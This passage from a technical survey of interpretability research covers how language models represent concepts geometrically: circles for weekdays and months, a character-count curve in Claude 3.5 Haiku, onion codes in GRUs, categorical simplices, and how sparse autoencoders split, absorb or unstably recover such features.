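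⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′,

where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe: multiply every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then use the ordinary inner product. The causal inner product is therefore a form of whitening, based on the vocabulary. The raw coordinates aren't meaningless either. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), the ordinary inner product partly tracks meaning in LLaMA-2, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

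Each of these choices amounts to an invertible linear map, so some properties of a shape stay the same under all of them. Such a map can turn a circle into an ellipse but never into a line segment, and it preserves the number of dimensions a set spans. It doesn't preserve angles, lengths or shares of variance. If you stretch one axis of the 24-hour clock's plane by a factor of three, that axis goes from 50% of the variance to 90%, and anyone who keeps only enough dimensions to explain 90% of the variance will conclude that the clock is a line. An SAE's squared error depends on raw variance, so the raw coordinates are the ones to examine if you plan to train one.

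Scaling every activation to length 1 is a more drastic step because it is nonlinear and discards the strength of a concept. It can make a shape easier to see, but it also hides anything the network encodes only in length.

### From a template to a tested shape

A template keeps a sentence fixed and varies one or two words. Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", combining seven days with seven durations to make 49 prompts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) instead used ordinary prose to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text. They removed the line breaks from varied passages, inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the activations of all tokens with the same character count. Averaging over unrelated passages cancels much of the variation from other sources,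 whereas the wording of a single template affects every activation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these averages vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The number of components that account for a substantial share of the variance gives an estimate of the span dimension. A plot of only the first two components can miss much of the shape. Engels and colleagues usually found their circles in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the concept was present. The full shape was therefore closer to a cone. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the same weekdays and months from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and shows that the rings also weave up and down.

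The intrinsic dimension can be measured more locally by repeating the PCA on a small neighbourhood. For the whole clock, two components account for equal shares of the variance, but within 15° either side of any point, a single direction accounts for over 99%. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough that noise doesn't dominate and narrow enough that the manifold is nearly flat within it. Seven weekdays may be too few for any width to meet both conditions, so it is safer to test the order of the values.

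For longer series, Modell and colleagues connect each activation to its nearest neighbours and measure distances along the connections. They did this for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, with ten neighbours per point. Ranking the years by their distance from 1900 put them in almost exact chronological order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. However, one false connection between two distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can distort many of the distances, and they say that the connections often need pruning by hand.

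A null baseline shows what the same analysis would find without the supposed structure. For a ring, you can calculate this by counting the possible cyclic orders. Seven points around a centre have (7 − 1)!/2 = 360, ignoring the starting point and the direction. Randomly placed weekdays therefore have a 1 in 360 chance of falling into the right order in any one plane, and about a 1 in 90 chance of doing so in at least one of four planes. Twelve months have almost 20 million orders, so a correct ring of months is much stronger evidence. For interventions, the usual baseline is a random subspace with as many dimensions as the candidate. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this control in Llama-3.1 70B.

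The last step is steering, which involves moving an activation along the shape and comparing the effect on the output with that of a path of equal length that leaves the shape, as Gupta and colleagues did for the weekday ring. The comparison is more informative than a smooth change in the output, because a network is a continuous function and its probabilities change smoothly along any path. The evidence is also stronger if the path passes through other values of the concept, so that an activation moved from Monday to Wednesday produces Tuesday in between.

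### Concepts that fit a single direction

Many concepts seem to need only one direction. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that a simple linear probe consistently separates true from false statements across topics and datasets. A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Park and colleagues studied contrasts such as male and female in LLaMA-2 and proved that one of their two definitions of a linear representation corresponds to linear probing and the other to steering.

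A single direction works for truth and gender, but these concepts have only two values, and a straight line always joins two points. A curve can appear only when a concept has at least three values, so this success is little evidence about the shape of concepts with a range of values.

An accurate linear probe for a number doesn't mean that the network stores the number on a line. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from Haiku's activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for the 150 counts followed a curve that twisted through several dimensions. A probe needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily, and a curve can have such a direction while bending in others.

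### Weekdays, months and the irreducibility test

A plane may simply hold two one-dimensional concepts. Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether a two-dimensional concept reduces to smaller ones. They allow any rotation and shift of its coordinates, then split the coordinates into two groups, a and b. The concept is reducible if its distribution satisfies either of two conditions:

- It is separable, meaning that a and b are independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
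- It is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because b stays constant. Dog breeds would be an example if each had its own direction and only one were present at a time.

A circle meets neither condition. Knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line passes through more than two points on the circle.

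Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, meaning how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin straight band. Their band extends to either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. With this band, an evenly filled circle scores about 0.22, and seven exact points on a circle score 2/7, or 0.29. Two equally common concepts that never occur together score at least 0.5, because a band along one concept's points contains half of all the points.

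Engels and colleagues applied the scores to 1,000 groups of SAE atoms from GPT-2, with each group made up of atoms that point in similar directions. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. High scores therefore narrow the search, but several groups that ranked above these had no obvious interpretation. The researchers don't know whether they failed to understand those groups, whether most multidimensional concepts have more than two dimensions, or whether few such concepts exist.

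Entirely separate concepts can look like a circle when tested on a single plane. Suppose the seven weekdays are such concepts, represented by seven equally distant points in six dimensions. That space can be divided into three planes that each hold a third of the variance, and in one of them the days form a regular heptagon in calendar order. If neighbouring days are even slightly more similar than other pairs, PCA will select that plane first. The plot will show a perfect ring, though the points are almost as far from being a flat circle as seven points can be. A plot of a ring should therefore come with the share of variance that lies in its plane.

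Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama 143. For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle. They then replaced the starting day's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. It usually worked better than copying the five components.

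The intervention shows that the circle carries enough information to identify the starting day, but not that the model adds angles. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B adds months as plain numbers, it uses components that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12 as the months do. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about as many as it would get by guessing.

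It is less clear whether the circle is continuous. In Mistral 7B, the activations for "very early" on a given day shifted towards the previous day, and those for "very late" shifted towards the following day. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the arc between days doesn't encode the hours in Llama-3.1-8B. The models differ, but both results could also hold in one model if a point between Monday and Tuesday represented uncertainty about the day rather than a time of night.

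### The character-count curve

The strongest example of a curve that a model uses is in Gurnee and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines at the right place, the model has to infer the width of earlier lines, count the characters in the current one and determine whether the next word will fit. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in the 150 average activations at layer 2. The counts formed roughly a helix in the first three components and a more complex twist in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a span dimension of about 6.

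Two interventions support this description. Deleting the subspace of the leading components at an early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. The baseline was deleting a random subspace of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues then took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. The model's prediction of whether the line would break changed to match the new count, even when they altered only the six-dimensional part.

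They also traced how the model uses the curve. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the current count with the width of an earlier line. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are only weakly aligned, with a maximum cosine of about 0.25. Inside one of these heads, the directions for each width and a slightly smaller count are almost parallel, with a cosine close to 1, so the head responds strongly just before the line is full. This would be impossible if the model stored each number on a single direction, because their product would keep growing with either number instead of peaking near the boundary.

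On a line, keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart would also require the activation for 150 to be enormous compared with that for 1. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between these two options, and Gurnee and colleagues show why it has ripples. Suppose the representation of each count should be similar only to those of its neighbours. When this pattern is compressed into a few dimensions, counts farther away become negatively related, and those beyond them become positively related again. Gurnee and colleagues observed these alternating stripes in the model's activations and reproduced them by projecting an idealised circle from 150 dimensions to five. Similar ripples occur in the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

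### Concepts stored by magnitude

Each of these shapes has its own flat subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found an exception in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. They trained GRUs to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. The smallest networks used the same token directions for every position and marked the position by magnitude, rather than giving each position its own subspace as one would expect.

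Suppose the sequence is b, d, a, and the vector is 1·b + 0.1·d + 0.01·a. The output layer picks the largest contribution, b. The network then receives b as its next input and removes b's contribution, which leaves d as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. This takes less space than giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions, which would require 270 directions. The networks had 48 or 64 dimensions.

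Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how a vector stores a sequence of tokens. For each one, they tried to replace a token inside the vector and checked whether the network produced the edited sequence. The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace, and the second was that each pair of adjacent tokens has one. They tested the third with an onion edit, which adds the difference between two token vectors, scaled to suit the position.

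| Size of the vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per adjacent pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also worked in large networks that do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The crucial evidence for one is that both linear methods failed in the small networks. The search did find linear subspaces in equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs, so a weak search doesn't fully explain the failure. When the team prevented the onion edit from scaling properly with position, its accuracy in the networks of size 64 fell from 87% to 21%.

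PCA could easily miss an onion code, because if you vary one position at a time, you see the same cloud of token directions each time, only smaller. We don't know whether onion codes matter in large language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn them, since they also have to pack many concepts into relatively few dimensions, but didn't test any transformers.

### Categories as simplices

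Categories without a natural order need a different shape. "Is an animal" has no obvious opposite, so Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent it by a vector with a definite length, where earlier work used only a direction. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish then forms a polytope, a solid with those vectors as its corners. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that this polytope is typically a simplex, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron and in which no corner is a mixture of the others. Park and colleagues derived a relation between the hierarchy of concepts and the angles between their vectors. They tested the theory in Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

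Random points can produce much the same geometry, which is a serious problem for this evidence. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and in 4,096 dimensions almost any set of up to 4,097 points forms a simplex. Two random directions in that space are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques both of Park and colleagues' papers, argues that the perpendicular directions and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. They are therefore weak evidence for a hierarchy unless they are clearer for real categories than for random groups of words.

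A simplex may also result from the training objective. In the final layer of networks trained to classify, class representations converge to the corners of a simplex, an effect called neural collapse. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work that extends this explanation to language models by treating next-token prediction as a kind of classification. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical arrangement to the statistics of text. Under either explanation, a simplex could be real without being specific to the concept under study.

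### Age, temperature, colour and dates

Bhalla and colleagues applied the template method to a range of continuous concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Age, temperature, dates and several others formed smooth curves or surfaces, and nearby points on each had similar meanings. Colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along the other dimension.

They then moved activations in small steps between the average activations for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly and in the expected direction. The same happened when the model had to name a colour from its hexadecimal code or describe a temperature in words. This shows that the differences between the averages affect the output. It is weaker evidence for the curve, because a step between two neighbouring averages is nearly the same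 along a straight line as along a curve. A stricter test would follow the curve between distant values, such as from red to green through yellow, and compare the result with a straight path between them.

### Why curves arise

Part of the explanation may be that a linear map can read more functions of a quantity from a curve that bends through more dimensions. Modell and colleagues point out that if a network stores a quantity z on a gentle arc, a later layer can read z itself with a linear map, but not z² or other functions of z.

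They also explain how distances along a curve could acquire a meaning. They assume that each value of a concept has its own direction, that these directions vary continuously, and that for nearby values z and z′ the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between them. For vectors of length 1,

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²,

where φ(z) is the vector for z. Each small step along the curve is thus √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps makes the length of a whole path proportional to the distance it covers in the concept, even if the curve folds back so far that the straight-line distance means nothing.

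Modell and colleagues tested this in three cases. For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, distances along the ring and distances in the calendar had a correlation of 0.97. The support was weaker for colours in the same model. GPT-2 had years in the right order, but with recent years farther apart than earlier ones. When the researchers measured time as log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation reached 0.99. On this scale, the years around 1999 are about six times as far apart as those around 1900. But the researchers chose this scale after ordinary calendar time had failed to fit, and any correctly ordered series will fit under some rescaling. The log scale is supported mainly by its simplicity and plausible interpretation.

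The theory takes the similarity function as given, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive it from text in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They observe that how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. In a suitably normalised table of these frequencies, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The slowest sine and cosine complete one cycle per year and together place the months on a circle, while the faster ones add ripples to it.

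In many cases the frequencies fall off roughly exponentially with distance. For a large number of evenly spaced values on a cycle, the nth sine and cosine then have a variance proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is the range of the fall-off and half the cycle has length 1. If the range is long, the variances fall as 1/n², so the basic circle has about 61% of the variance and the first ripple 15%. If it is very short, the first several are nearly equal, and every value is about equally far from every other. The circle and the simplex are thus two ends of one continuum, and a ring that spans only two dimensions is an idealisation.

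A series with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve in the same way. Karkada and colleagues found that their predictions closely matched both Wikipedia word embeddings and language model activations. The theory also explains why linear probes succeed on such curves, since the sum of a few waves approximates a straight line. The best probe's squared error falls as you include more components, but it falls slowly when the concept has several dimensions.

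Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their table, then trained 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a ring in the right order. Many other words are seasonal: "ski", for example, is more common near "December" than near "August". Co-occurrences with these words therefore also carry information about the order of the months. In a separate test, a handful of such words was enough to restore the order.

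These embeddings contain the ring even though they do no arithmetic, so finding a ring in a language model is little evidence that the model computes with it. Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings, which give each word a single vector, and say there is still no theory of how context changes the shape.

### How the checks mislead

The prompt template sometimes produces the curve seen in a plot of a concept's activations. Karkada and colleagues cite an experiment in which the prompt was a random walk on a grid, and the model's representations took the shape of that grid. The shape can also depend on the surrounding words. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the representations of the months became more circular from one layer to the next. And if a template for temperature varies only a number, the resulting curve may reflect numbers in general rather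 than temperature. For these reasons, it helps to repeat the plot with several templates, with the values spelled out in words, and on natural text.

PCA can make a series with no particular shape look curved. A random walk in thousands of dimensions has no preferred direction, but its first principal component is close to half a cosine wave over the length of the walk and explains 61% of the variance. The second is close to a full wave and explains 15%. Since cos 2t = 2cos² t − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. An arc in the first two components therefore shows only that nearby values are more similar than distant ones. A random walk with the same number of points is a good baseline for an open curve. A closed ring is less likely to appear by chance, because the last value has to return to the first.

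Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the later components, which are easily dismissed as noise, may be essential to the distances the network needs. The ripples in Haiku's count seem to support this. Modell and colleagues had to project their text embeddings to a few components before the distances matched a simple calendar or colour wheel, but they saw clear structure in what they had removed. They suspect that the model represents similarity in a richer way than their simple distances do.

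Probes with labels have a different weakness: they can find the shape you ask for even when the activations don't have it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear map can usually send 49 activations to any points you like, including a circle with the weekdays in the wrong order. Engels and colleagues limited their probe to five components for this reason. Even so, a circle probe from layer 8 of Mistral had no effect at layer 6, while a probe based on an SAE plane found without labels still worked there. A fit should at least succeed on unseen examples and fail with shuffled labels.

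A probe may also target the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues first used probes to study how Haiku breaks lines, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They found the right ones only after examining the model's dictionary atoms. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that for concepts like emotions, it is hard even to propose a set of values and distances to test. Checks on known concepts can therefore show that a method's assumption fails somewhere in a network, but not how often it fails for concepts nobody has thought of.

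### Whether a curve still counts as linear

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept most of these curves. Olah argues that the hypothesis had conflated two claims, that concepts are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second more important. It requires the network to combine concepts by adding their vectors, and to represent a stronger presence of a concept with a longer vector in the same direction. A circle of weekdays can meet both requirements if the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the strength. Engels and colleagues found cones of this form, and they also call their circles linear in this wider sense.

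On this view, each point on a curve defines a ray that acts like an ordinary one-dimensional concept with a fixed meaning. Linear probes and steering vectors work because a particular value, such as Tuesday, still corresponds to a direction. But there are infinitely many such rays, and none is special. Olah suggests treating the rays as one multidimensional concept if the representation is continuous, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

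The reply weakens the objection to dictionary methods. A few atoms or one block can still represent a curve that lies in a flat subspace and adds to everything else, as with the clock. But onion representations are still a problem for these methods. In an onion, lengthening a token's vector changes the token's position in the sequence, not its strength, and every position shares the same subspace. A dictionary could still find the token directions, but the sizes of the latents would encode the order of the sequence, so someone who looks only at which latents are active would miss it.

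## Using single directions: what sparse autoencoders recover and what they split

A single direction is the right unit for a concept that varies only in strength, such as how strongly a passage reads as legal text. A sparse autoencoder has a good chance of finding such directions if only a few concepts are active at once and each sometimes occurs without the others. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) point out that no dictionary can separate two concepts that always occur together.

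The user then has to choose the width of the dictionary (its number of atoms), how many latents may be active per token, and the rule that limits them, such as TopK or an L1 penalty. Reconstruction error is a poor guide, because extra atoms and extra active latents nearly always reduce it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual advice as training SAEs of several widths and evaluating each one. This takes a lot of compute, and the results can be confusing, because a wider dictionary doesn't just add new concepts to the narrower one.

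### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a general latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, a latent for punctuation marks may be replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In absorption, the general latent remains but no longer activates on some of the inputs it used to cover. Bussmann and colleagues found this when they trained SAEs of increasing size on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In the SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which now had latents of their own.

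Sparsity explains both effects. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for female names and one for Lily. Separate atoms need two active latents of size 1. A single atom halfway between the two vectors gives the same reconstruction with one latent of size √2, or about 1.41. Both the L0 and the L1 penalty are therefore lower when the general latent is inactive. For the same reason, an autoencoder can learn one atom for "red triangle" instead of separate atoms for the colour and the shape.

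The standard test for absorption uses the first letter of a token. A probe on the raw activations finds where the model represents the letter. The test then counts how often the letter's main latents fail to represent it and a more specific latent does so instead. Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK, a version of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens, on Gemma-2-2B with 40 active latents per token. They measured an absorption rate of 0.49, and BatchTopK needed an average of three latents per letter.

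Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found complete absorption of first letters in 21% of cases for a BatchTopK SAE on GPT-2. Across ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours, a measure that counts partial absorption averaged 55%. In an SAE for Mistral-7B, they found 77 latents that responded to names of months, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total activation. When a latent doesn't activate, that is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

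### Instability between runs

To measure how much a dictionary depends on the random starting weights, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They said that an atom reappeared in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Stable atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable ones in at most 5%. They also compared other ways of enforcing sparsity:

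| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 penalty almost eliminated unstable atoms but made reconstruction worse. More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point. For TopK with 64 active latents, the share levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

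Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a looser definition, under which a stable atom needs a match in both of two other runs. In Pythia-70M, 64% of atoms were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The last setting allows half as many active latents as the activation has coordinates, so the code is hardly sparse, and most of its latents almost never fired. Atoms with close neighbours were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region leaves more freedom in where to put them. The closeness of an atom's neighbours predicted its stability better than how often its latent fired.

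Unstable atoms seem to matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and this still damaged GPT-2's predictions less. Many unstable latents responded to word fragments or punctuation. But their atoms together span a subspace that recurs from run to run, so SAEs from different runs may have different axes within the same subspace, as could happen if several atoms tiled a curve.

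To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. However, if four atoms are evenly spaced in a plane and the set is rotated within it, each original atom is always within 45° of a rotated one, which is close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. The failures therefore suggest that many of the learned atoms lay outside the plane. The threshold also means that a dictionary could divide a plane differently in every run and still appear perfectly stable.

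Stability is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few atoms were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the latents could score well.

### How many atoms a multidimensional concept needs

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some splitting follows from geometry. Take a concept whose activations have length t and lie in a d-dimensional subspace. Suppose a dictionary of N atoms must reconstruct each of them to within an error ε, with at most k atoms active. If k is less than d, they prove that

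N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where C doesn't depend on ε. If k is at least d, then d atoms reconstruct the concept exactly.

A rough count explains the exponent. N atoms form on the order of N^k sets of k atoms, and each set spans a flat slice of the subspace. The share of the sphere within ε of one slice is proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). For the slices to cover the sphere, N^k (ε/t)^(d−k) must exceed some constant, and solving for N gives the bound.

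For a concept that fills the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, comparing areas gives these minimum numbers of atoms, if latents may be negative:

| Atoms active at once | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The difference grows with the dimension. For d = 6, making the error ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100,000 with one active atom, by 100 with two and by 10 with three.

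The theorem assumes that the concept fills a patch of the directions in its subspace. The circular clock does this in its plane, but the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't in its six-dimensional subspace. With one active atom, a smooth curve needs a number of atoms roughly proportional to 1/ε, however many dimensions it spans.

The condition that k is less than d matters even more in practice. An SAE with 64 active latents could use two of them for a circle, so the theorem doesn't force it to split the circle. The bound becomes relevant when many concepts have to share a few active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with TopK SAEs on artificial data. When they reduced the total number of active latents from 64 to 32, the number of atoms that made up 90% of a 16-dimensional concept rose from 32 to 647. The number for four-dimensional concepts stayed at about eight. The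 smaller counts, 32 and 8, are two atoms per dimension, as expected from a basis whose latents can't be negative.

### Why an L1 penalty favours extra atoms

The second theorem applies even when the dictionary already contains a perfect basis for the concept. Let v₁, …, v_d be d perpendicular atoms of length 1 that span the subspace, and let hⱼ be the coordinate of an activation h along vⱼ. For each activation, choose the code a that minimises

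½‖h − Da‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

Because the atoms are perpendicular, each latent can be optimised separately. The best value is hⱼ moved towards zero by λ, or zero if |hⱼ| is less than λ. This operation is called soft thresholding. Where every latent is active, the reconstruction falls short by λ in every coordinate, which leaves the residual

r = λ Σⱼ sign(hⱼ) vⱼ.

If we add an atom w of length 1 with coordinates c₁, …, c_d, its inner product with the residual is λ(|c₁| + … + |c_d|) for activations whose coordinates have the same signs as those of w. Giving w a small latent lowers the squared-error term at this rate and raises the penalty at the rate λ. The absolute coordinates of a unit vector sum to more than 1 unless it lies along an axis, so adding any direction in the subspace other than an axis reduces the loss for some activations. It can't increase the loss for the rest, because its latent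 can stay at zero.

This is why training on the 24-hour clock tends to produce an extra atom at 3 a.m. Without it, at λ = 0.1, the midnight and 6 a.m. latents are both 0.607 at that hour, and the loss is 0.131. The extra atom lowers the loss to 0.095, with a single active latent of 0.9.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove the result for activations spread evenly over a sphere, with λ less than t/√d. They also show that spare copies of basis atoms aren't a stable solution, because a slight rotation of a copy reduces the loss. But the theorem assumes the best possible code for every activation, which a trained encoder may not produce. It also doesn't cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty, and they acknowledge that TopK training doesn't necessarily produce a fragmented dictionary.

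The same shrinkage can make a concept disappear. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers activations that combine a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with variation spread over many dimensions. Suppose both have strength 1 and the penalty shrinks each latent by 0.1, so the cue's latent is 0.9. If the variation covers 400 dimensions, each coordinate is typically about 0.05, so the penalty sets most of its latents to zero, and on average at most 5.4% of the variation's squared length remains. This happens even with a perfect basis. The paper proves a similar result for TopK.

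They also tested latents that seemed to detect reasoning, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated words into unrelated text activated between 45% and 90% of these latents. An SAE may therefore find a reliable sign of a complex concept rather than the concept itself.

### Whether manifolds use up the dictionary

If extra atoms on a manifold keep reducing the loss, a wider SAE may spend its atoms there and never reach rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a budgeting problem. Concept i occurs in a share pᵢ of activations and has an average loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ atoms. An ideal SAE with N atoms minimises

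Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N.

If every concept is a single direction, each needs only one latent, and an SAE with N latents finds the N most common concepts. For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls gradually, as n^(−β), when n latents are assigned to a manifold, and that the frequency of the ith most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)). The number of concepts found then grows in proportion to N if β is greater than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, doubling N finds only 62% more concepts. In a simulation with one very common manifold and otherwise simple concepts, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million concepts.

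Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because both exponents are uncertain. They suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents fire in Gemma Scope. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 to −0.74, would give a negative α under their formula, so this estimate is doubtful. Another estimate, 0.07 to 0.34, comes from scaling laws for language models and relies on the speculative assumption that those laws reflect the frequencies of concepts.

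To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05 and could occupy at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because the strength of a concept varies. They also consider it the best argument that manifolds don't cause serious problems, though the ripples seen in real curves could change the result.

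Evidence from real dictionaries is also mostly reassuring. If thousands of atoms shared a manifold, many should have near-identical neighbours, but Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in Gemma Scope. In SAEs for Mistral-7B and GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found modest redundancy: clusters of similar atoms typically contained about twice as many atoms as the dimensions needed to explain 80% of their variance. However, a search for similar atoms would miss a concept that the SAE had spread over very different directions.

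### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues are much more optimistic about wider dictionaries. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a true dictionary of M, with nonnegative weights, and that no set of 2K atoms is close to linearly dependent, which resembles the spark condition. Earlier theorems showed that sufficiently varied inputs then determine the true dictionary, given M and K. Peng and colleagues add that no dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with a maximum of fewer than K active atoms per input, and that any exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K active atoms for some inputs.

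Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the true dictionary, so the more useful result concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the frequency of atom i, and let T(m) be the total frequency of all the atoms after the m most common. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of m atoms with close to the lowest possible loss recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more of the list, starting with the commonest atoms. They give the example of someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". A tree on its own then needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words are no less economical.

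The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/i², it covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, and √m is only about 362 when m is 131,072. It also requires the limit on active atoms to match the true K. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the theorem guarantees and tolerated some error in K.

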